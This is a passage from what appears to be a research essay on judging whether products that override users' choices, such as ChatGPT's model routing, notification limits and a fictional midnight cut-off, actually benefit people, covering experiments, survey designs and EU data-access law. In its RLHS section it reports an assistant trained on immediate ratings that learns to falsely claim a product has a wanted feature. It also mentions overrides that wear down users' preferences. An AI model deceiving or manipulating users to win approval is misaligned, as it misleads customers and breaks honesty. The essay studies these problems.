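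| Policy | Daily limit raised by | Alerts sent | Open rate | Daily active users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything | 0 | +16.8% | −12.0% | +0.41% |
| Send everything | 2 | +25.0% | −15.5% | +0.50% |
| Learned, κ = 0.2 | 2 | −5.8% | +8.0% | +0.20% |
| Learned, κ = 0.4 | 0 | −13.1% | +14.5% | −0.34% |
| Learned, κ = 0.6 | 1 | −12.7% | +14.7% | −0.22% |

With κ at 0.2, the learned policy sent fewer alerts than the existing rule and brought in slightly more daily users. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that accounting for later effects can improve users' experience. But sending every alert brought in even more daily users, so the case for the learned policy depends on how much people value fewer interruptions, which the test didn't measure. A higher open rate doesn't show this, because it rises whenever a system drops the alerts people were least likely to open. The share of users who kept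 notifications on didn't change significantly under any policy. The test also can't show which value of κ is right, because the daily limit changed along with κ.

O'Brien and colleagues planned to add randomness and record unsent alerts in future, so that they would no longer have to guess κ.

Facebook did randomise when it estimated what it calls long-run user value, but it randomised the people who post. *Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling* (Lada, Liu and colleagues, 2022) starts from the idea that showing someone a post she likes less today can be worthwhile if it encourages the post's author to keep posting. Suppose she values one post at 0.8, but its author won't post again whatever happens. She values another at 0.6, and its author will post again only if people respond. If tomorrow's value counts half as much as today's, the second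 post is worth 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, which is more than the first.

To find such authors, Facebook showed the posts of a random 2% of authors to more of their followers. These authors received 26% more likes and posted 0.19% more. Lada and colleagues then trained one model to predict posting with the boost, another to predict it without, and a third to predict the difference between the two using the author's characteristics. When they split authors by the third model's most important characteristic, the boost raised posting by 1.5% in one group and 0.11% in the other. Facebook uses such a model to rank its feed. The experiment provides evidence about how much people post, but it is only an assumption that the extra posts make followers better off.

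### Replies from an assistant

Off-policy evaluation gets harder still when the action is a chatbot's reply. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The weight is the new model's probability for the reply divided by the old model's, so small differences multiply across tokens and make the weight unstable. If the new model gives every token in a 100-token reply a probability 10% higher than the old one did, the weight is 1.1^100, or about 13,800.

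A company can avoid this if it only wants to know whether to override the user's choice of model. The only actions are then switching and not switching, and the only propensity it needs is the probability that the router, the software that decides which model answers, switches. But if the router always switches certain messages, there is no overlap for those messages. One switch can also change the rest of the conversation, and the log doesn't record how the user would have responded to the reply she never saw.

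Researchers can generate the missing reply by replaying the conversation with another model. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, did something similar with 14 scripted conversations about emotional difficulties, designed by a clinical psychologist. They sent the same ten user messages from each script to three OpenAI models, five times each, and had an automated grader score the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10:

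| | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Noticing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

Empathy scores didn't differ significantly between GPT-4o and the newer models, though many users had complained that the newer models lacked GPT-4o's warmth. The newer models were better at detecting a crisis but more likely to give advice that went too far. In the conversation about panic attacks, the advice score fell from 9.68 for GPT-4o to 7.64 for GPT-5-mini.

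Replaying a conversation with scripted user messages works for judging a model's reply, but not for measuring how the reply affects people. The user's eighth message is the same whether the model has comforted her, annoyed her or persuaded her to call a friend, even though a real user might have left the conversation by then.

The grader is another weak point because it is a language model. Keeman and Keeman cite research in which superficial features of a reply, particularly apologetic language, shifted AI graders' judgements of safety by up to 98%. To reduce this problem, they scored each quality separately against clinical definitions. If users and the grader disagree about empathy, either could be wrong, since users may be responding to a tone that the grader's definition leaves out.

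A grader model may also share the assistant's mistakes. Suppose an assistant gives harmful advice in 100 of 1,000 conversations, and a grader whose errors are independent of the assistant's would catch 90 of them. If 60 of the 100 come from a false belief that both models learned from similar training data, the grader will miss all 60 and catch about 36 of the other 40. The measured error rate will then be about 3.6%, when the true rate is 10%. Human experts who grade a random sample can reveal the undercount, provided they don't hold the same false belief.

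Researchers can also have a language model play the user. Unlike a script, the model can react to each reply, but its reactions are predictions of how a real user would react. If the prompt gives the simulated user fixed goals, the assistant may be unable to change that user's preferences at all, so an override that works by wearing down people's preferences would look harmless. If the researchers let the preferences change, the result depends on how malleable they make those preferences, as in the simulations of recommender systems.

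### Training on simulated hindsight

Simulation has worked better for a narrower problem, in which people rate an assistant before they know how its advice turned out. Companies commonly train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies that people rate highly. A shopping assistant can earn a high rating by falsely saying that a television has the feature a customer wants. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking for the rating only after simulating what happens following the purchase.

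One language model played the customer, predicted the outcome and gave the rating. Smaller models were then trained on 10,000 comparisons between replies. The simulated outcome depends on what the customer buys, not on what the assistant claimed about it, so the assistant gains nothing by raising false hopes. Errors in the simulation still matter, though. If the simulation wrongly predicts that refurbished laptops never break, the assistant will learn to recommend them.

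Liang and colleagues then tested the assistants on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could question one of the two assistants before deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and could return it. A purchase scored −1 if it failed the requirement. Otherwise, its score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scored 0.

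| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at immediate ratings would have seen no reason to prefer either assistant. The difference in outcomes is large, but the results come from only ten scenarios with prepared replies, so they may generalise less well than one would expect from the very small p-values.

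The study also avoids the hardest parts of evaluating an override. Participants judged by a requirement the researchers had given them, so the assistant couldn't change what they wanted. Buyers learned the truth about the product within the same session and never had to live with it. People who bought nothing received no further information, so someone the assistant had talked out of a good purchase couldn't regret it. The simulation could check a product against a list of features, but a company simulating a user's life a year after an override would already need to know the effect it is trying to estimate.

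### When ChatGPT changed the model

In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some messages to a model the user hadn't selected. OpenAI had announced this for conversations that showed signs such as acute distress. By the end of the month it also covered "sensitive and emotional topics", according to a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, quoted by Willison (2025). Each switch was temporary and applied to a single message, and ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* reported that users had no way to turn the switching off.

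OpenAI published its main evidence in October. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) mentions the switching, but mostly describes an update to GPT-5, the default model. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared its replies in difficult conversations with GPT-4o's, and an automated grader compared it with the previous GPT-5:

| Topic | Undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | Acceptable replies, judged by the automated grader |
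|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 39% fewer | 27% before the update, 92% after |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% fewer | 77% before, 91% after |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 42% fewer | 50% before, 97% after |

The clinicians' comparison is more relevant because many of the users who objected had chosen GPT-4o. The clinicians reviewed over 1,800 replies and agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. The automated scores deserve less weight because OpenAI used the same written guides to good and bad replies to train the model and to score it. If a guide is wrong about what helps, a model trained on it will still score well. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) also compares the August and October versions of the default model.

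This is reasonable evidence that GPT-5 gives better replies than GPT-4o in the hardest cases. In Keeman and Keeman's script about a minor who self-harms, GPT-4o also did badly at first, scoring 3.6 for noticing the crisis, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. But OpenAI picked its test conversations because models were likely to fail in them, and the router caught much milder ones. The Decoder later reported complaints that the router reacted to people venting about work or describing violence in a game of Dungeons & Dragons. A safer reply does little for these users, who still lose the model they chose.

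To support a claim that users were better off, OpenAI could randomly choose which users to switch among those who had picked another model. It would keep each person in the same group, because one reply affects the rest of the conversation. Withholding a safer model from someone who may be suicidal would be hard to justify, but OpenAI could randomise the milder cases, where the argument for overriding is weakest. It would then have to ask both groups how they were some weeks later, as the British study of chatbot advice did, and include people who had stopped using ChatGPT.

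There should be enough people to study. By the rule of thumb used earlier, detecting a difference of a twentieth of a standard deviation takes about 6,400 people per group. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which is 15,000 of every 10 million. Only some of them would have picked another model, and only some would answer a survey, but the router also covers many other conversations.

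OpenAI's October post contains no such comparison, and users' later comments can't replace it. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the #keep4o campaign to save GPT-4o. Loss of choice and control was a recurring theme, and 27% of the posts expressed an attachment to the model, such as a sense of companionship. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts and found that people also questioned whether newer models were adequate replacements. Both studies explain what some users felt they had lost, but people who were content with the switch had little reason to use the hashtag.

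The self-published *GPT 4o Accessibility Impacts Report* surveyed GPT-4o users, including people with disabilities, and found that those who benefited most from the model as an aid also reported losing the most support when they were switched away from it. The report compares the benefit to the effect of antidepressants or exercise. A correlation among 255 respondents can't support that comparison, because people who were doing better may have rated the model more highly.

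According to Wu, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Many of these users had chosen that model, and OpenAI can no longer give it to even a random few of them unless it brings the model back.

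## Designs that separate benefit from approval the system produced

If OpenAI had randomised its model switching and surveyed both groups, each group would still have judged by its own standard. An ordinary experiment gives two of the four ratings, V(x0; s0) and V(x1; s1), needed to separate benefit from preference shaping. Evaluators can borrow methods from medicine and economics to estimate the other two or to manage without them.

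### Goals recorded beforehand

A company can ask users what they want before it overrides their choices, and later score the outcomes against their answers. *Response shift masks the treatment impact on patient reported outcomes (PROs)* describes a medical questionnaire that offers a way to do this. Patients name the five areas of life that matter most to them, rate how well each is going, and divide 100 points among the areas by importance. The score is the average of the ratings, weighted by those points.

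In an invented example, a subscriber names only two areas:

| | Rating if overridden | Rating if honoured | Weight before | Weight three months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never missing an upload | 50 | 90 | 60% | 30% |
| Undisturbed evenings | 90 | 50 | 40% | 70% |

The override scores 66 by her original weights, and honouring her choice scores 74. By her later weights, the override scores 78 and honouring her choice scores 62. A company that let her choose the weights again at the end would report a gain of 16 points instead of a loss of 8.

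The study gave the questionnaire to patients who had lost all their teeth, and let them name different areas of life at three months. The researchers assumed that patients who named different areas had changed their idea of a good life, though some may just have thought of other things that day. To evaluate an override, the company should score outcomes by the areas users listed before it, and use a second list, made afterward, to see how much users have changed.

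Recorded goals go out of date because tastes change even without an override. The user also rates each area after the override, by which time her standard for an undisturbed evening may have become stricter or looser. Counting alerts after 10 p.m. would avoid this problem. Her stated goals may also be no wiser than her settings, especially if the question is leading. In their experiment on phone use, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song introduced their question about ideal use by mentioning both people who want to use their phones less and people who are happy as they are. Sunstein's survey on self-control had mentioned only people with a problem.

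### Letting each group judge the other's outcome

In cross-judging, members of the holdout rate what happened to overridden users, and overridden users rate what happened to the holdout. For its rule about alerts, YouTube could show everyone two short records of a subscriber's month, one with every alert and one with a quiet phone, and ask how good each month would have been for them. This would supply the two missing ratings: holdout members' rating of the quiet phone, by the standard the override hasn't changed, and overridden users' rating of the alerts, by the new standard. Because each person rates both records, the comparison works even if one group has started giving everything lower scores.

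The main weakness is that reading about a month differs from living through it. Gilbert and Ebert's students wrongly expected that being unable to swap a photograph would not affect how much they liked it. YouTube could check for this by comparing how people rate their own month with how they rate a record of a similar one. If the groups disagree about the quiet phone, that still doesn't show who is right, because holdout members may be undervaluing something they have never tried.

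Cross-judging seems to be untested on overrides. Facebook's survey about adverts and the British study of chatbot advice, for example, asked people only about their own experience. The nearest parallel is health researchers' surveys of patients' partners, but partners aren't neutral judges. In *The measurement of response shift in patients with advanced prostate cancer*, the partners' standards shifted too, sometimes when the patients' did not. Judges should therefore be people whom the override hasn't affected, even indirectly.

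### Re-rating the past by today's standard

Health researchers call a change in how patients judge their own condition a "response shift", and often look for it with a "then-test". Patients rate their health before treatment and again afterwards, when they also re-rate their earlier health by their current standard. Suppose a subscriber rated her notifications 6 before an override and 7 afterwards, but now rates the old arrangement 4. Her gain is 1 point if we compare the original ratings, and 3 points by her current standard.

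This assumes that she remembers the old arrangement accurately. *Is there a response shift in generic health-related quality of life* followed 73 patients for six months after surgery for glioma, a type of brain tumour. The 16 whose health had clearly worsened re-rated their starting point 0.13 lower on a health index than they had at the time. The 14 who had improved re-rated theirs 0.10 higher. Both groups remembered their earlier health as closer to how they felt now. If their standards had changed instead, we might expect the opposite, since someone who has become much sicker has reason to rate her old health higher than she did then.

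Chance could also explain some of it. A patient who happened to rate herself too high at the start will seem to have got worse, and when she is later asked to rate that first day again, she will probably give a lower rating. This is the selection effect that Chen and Risen found in studies of choice.

The result can also depend on when researchers ask. In *Impact of Response Shift on Time to Deterioration in Quality of Life*, breast cancer patients re-rated their original overall health at two later dates. Their new ratings were 0.6 points below the original at the first date, which was not a significant difference, and a significant 3.7 points below at the second. For fatigue and appetite loss, the shift was significant only at the first date.

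In *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015) studied how cancer patients arrive at their answers and concluded that the retrospective pretest replaces one set of biases with another. *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change*, a study of older hospital patients, adjusted the then-test for recall bias, apparently for the first time, and concluded that recall bias probably affects retrospective reports. A company has users' original ratings on file, so it could check their memories by asking them to recall those ratings. It should also give the same test to the holdout group, whose choices it didn't override, because any shift in that group can't be due to the override.

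Even with perfect memory, the then-test favours the company, because people rate both their past and their present by a standard the override may have produced. After becoming a conspiracy theorist, Bob would say that his old feed was terrible. The test is better at detecting a change in people's standards than at measuring benefit.

### Asking for a price after people have tried both

People who have lived with and without something can say what they would pay to keep it or get rid of it. Allcott and Kessler (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, measured this for letters that compare a household's energy use with its neighbours'. J-PAL's *The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States* describes the experiment, in which a utility in New York State randomly assigned 19,929 households to receive either no letters or up to four over the winter of 2014–15. With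 the last letter, recipients got a list of choices, such as a $10 cheque or a $9 cheque plus four more letters. Anyone who took the $9 valued the letters at $1 or more. These choices determined which cheque and letters a household received.

In Allcott and Kessler's study of letters about home energy use, recipients would pay $2.80 on average for a second year of letters, but 34% didn't want them even for free, and some of those would have paid to stop them. Gas meter readings showed that the letters saved energy. But households also bore about $2.10 each in costs such as time, discomfort and guilt, and the overall gain to society was only $0.77 per household. Ignoring those costs would have put the gain at $2.87, 3.7 times as much. Allcott and Kessler estimate that sending letters only to the households where they would do the most good would double the gain.

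The letters didn't override anyone's choice, and households could opt out. An override might have a larger unwilling minority, which would show up in a price list but not in an average rating. But prices are an imperfect measure. A reminder that the letters compared people with their neighbours lowered the average price by $0.69, about a quarter. People with more money can also offer more. And only recipients got the price list, so their answers reflected preferences that a winter of letters may already have changed. In the experiment by Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, four weeks without Facebook changed how much people wanted to be paid to give it up.

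*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) studied a related case, limits that people set for themselves, in an experiment with about 2,000 smartphone users. One randomly chosen group could set daily time limits for each app, which they usually couldn't cancel immediately. Some could keep using an app past its limit only after a delay of up to 20 minutes. According to The Hamilton Project's *Digital addiction* (2026), 89% of the group set limits although nobody paid them to. The group used social media persistently less than the control group and was willing to pay to keep the tool afterwards.

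This is good evidence that many people want help with sticking to their own limits. It is much weaker evidence about limits that a company imposes, since these users chose the apps and the number of minutes. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song also found that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems, so they may have offered too little for the tool. A company could use the same argument to dismiss any low price users put on its override, but it should do so only if it has measured the misjudgement separately, for example by asking people to predict their use and comparing their predictions with logged use.

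### Outcomes that don't depend on opinion

Debt, measured sleep and health are useful outcomes because they can differ from what an override has persuaded the user to believe. For example, a user may be convinced that she sleeps better when her wristband records that she doesn't. Self-reports don't provide this check, even when they are about sleep. Participants in the phone experiments reported losing less sleep to their phones, which is encouraging but could reflect what they expected to happen.

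Whoever chooses which outcomes count can determine the result. The gas meters were accurate, but a utility that looked only at them would have missed the cold rooms. A shopping app that blocks purchases on credit may reduce its users' debts, but also stop one of them from buying a car needed to get to work. A company could let users choose the outcomes in advance, from a list that includes some its override might make worse. Many overrides, such as replacing one song with another, have no outcome of this kind.

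### One audit that combines them

Dusk, a fictional video app, stops at midnight unless users disable the cut-off. One million adults have disabled it and watched past midnight in the last month. The company that makes Dusk now plans to apply the cut-off to everyone, claiming that those who disabled it will sleep better and be glad of the change.

The main test is how well people's evenings match the goals they recorded beforehand. Suppose the smallest gain that matters is 0.1 standard deviations. By the rule of thumb used earlier, detecting it takes 16/0.1² = 1,600 answers per group. If 40% of those who answer the first survey also answer the last, Dusk must start with 4,000 people per group. If only 3% respond to the first invitation, as at Facebook, Dusk must invite about 267,000 people for the two groups.

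Dusk randomises these 8,000 people only after they have stated their goals, and exempts half of them from the cut-off. It also exempts 10,000 other people, chosen at random and never surveyed, to see whether the cut-off makes people leave. A group of that size is enough to detect a rise in the share who leave from 10% to 11%. The holdout totals 14,000 people, or 1.4% of those eligible.

| When | What participants do |
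|---|---|
| Before assignment | State and weight their goals; rate their evenings |
| After the announcement, before the cut-off starts | Say whether they approve of it |
| Months 1 and 3 | Rate their evenings |
| Month 6 | Rate them again, judge records from both groups and take the then-test |
| Month 7 | Swap conditions |
| Month 8 | Choose between the cut-off and various sums of money, some of them real |

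Because participants swap conditions, everyone has tried both before naming a price. If the price depends on which condition came first, the order has affected what people want. The swap also lets researchers observe the people who started with the cut-off after it ends.

Some participants already wear sleep trackers. If average sleep varies between people with a standard deviation of an hour, detecting a 10-minute gain takes about 580 of these participants per group.

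Before it sees any data, Dusk publishes the results that would count against its claim, much as Allcott, Gentzkow and Song filed an analysis plan for their experiment:

| Measure | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|
| Match with recorded goals (main test) | The 95% interval rules out a gain of 0.1 standard deviations |
| Judgement of the holdout | They rate the months with the cut-off below the months without it |
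| Measured sleep | The 95% interval rules out a gain of 10 minutes |
| Leaving | At least one percentage point more of the overridden users leave |
| Price after trying both | The median user would have to receive money to accept the cut-off |

With 1,600 answers per group, the interval for the main test extends about 0.07 on either side of the estimate, so an estimate of zero would count against Dusk instead of being inconclusive. The table leaves out users' satisfaction with the cut-off because the cut-off itself might have produced it. Naming one main test also matters because five separate tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would have about a 23% chance of producing at least one.

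The averages could still hide harm to a minority. Suppose a quarter of participants, such as shift workers, said beforehand that they wanted to watch late. Only 400 of them per group would answer at month 6, enough to detect a harm of 0.2 standard deviations but not 0.1. Dusk should invite more of them if it wants its claim to cover them.

People who stop answering the survey need a separate analysis. Suppose 70% of the overridden users who answer say their evenings match their goals, compared with 62% of those who answer in the holdout, but 60% of each group doesn't answer. The true rate among all overridden users could then be anywhere from 28% to 88%. Dusk emails everyone, including people who have deleted the app, then picks 300 non-respondents per group at random and follows up by phone. Allcott and Kessler also followed up by mail and phone to learn whether non-respondents valued the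 letters differently.

Suppose 240 of each 300 answer, and 55% of the overridden users and 60% of the others say their evenings match their goals. Weighting these answers to represent everyone who didn't answer the month 6 survey brings both groups' overall rates to about 61%. Nearly all of the 8-point gain therefore came from differences in who had answered that survey. The 12% of each group who still can't be reached could change the result in either direction.

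### Who could run such an audit

Dusk could run all of this itself, because it controls who gets the cut-off and has the logs and email addresses. But it wants a particular answer, so an outside team should ideally hold the goals, conduct the surveys and analyse the results. In a real case, Meta agreed in 2026, subject to court approval, to default time limits and late-night restrictions for American teenagers. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, asks who will be able to establish independently whether these measures work.

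Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to data from platforms and search engines with over 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT joined this group as a search engine in August 2026, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, explain that Article 40(12) requires platforms to share data that is already public on their sites, and that Article 40(4), which took full effect in October 2025, lets researchers apply through a national regulator for internal data.

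An audit of overrides needs internal data. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) gives examples of data researchers can request, including what individual users saw, how they responded and the results of A/B tests. Commercial sensitivity doesn't automatically justify refusing a request. But Article 40 covers only data the company holds, and a company can object that the requested data don't exist. Researchers could ask for the results of a holdout that Dusk had run, but they couldn't use Article 40 to require Dusk to run one.

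The research must also concern "systemic risks" to the EU or measures to reduce them. These risks include serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, so research on a midnight cut-off would have a fair chance of qualifying, though research on whether people prefer fewer alerts might not.

Internal data have been very hard to get. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes the team's request for TikTok data on paid political content, which they submitted the day applications opened. Almost four months later, the Irish regulator, which handles most large platforms, rejected it on five of seven grounds. The team had not even proved that they were university researchers, because their documents weren't in an official language of the deciding authority. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame, and advise others to treat an application as a legal procedure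 and involve their university's lawyers from the start.

Regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said in a conference talk that none had succeeded by mid-September, according to Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). Weller also called platforms' catalogues of their internal data highly superficial, which makes it difficult to know what to ask for.

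Access to public data has also been disputed. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026) report in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* that the Commission had found X accepted only 4.7% of requests. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's promise of free access to generous volumes of data, though Samuel (2026) points out in *X's Data Access Remedies* that researchers can only test the promise by applying. Even with access, public posts wouldn't show whose choices X had overridden.

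Researchers with internal data would still have to trust the platform that supplied it. A Commission official quoted in Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS* recommends checking such data against other sources, including court documents and transparency reports. The data would also lack most of what the Dusk audit measures. Stravato Emes (2026) argues in *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* that platform data can show what a system did but not how it affected people. To learn about those effects, researchers would have to recruit Dusk's users and record their goals before the cut-off began. They would also need the users' consent and Dusk's cooperation to match each answer to whether that person's choice had been honoured.
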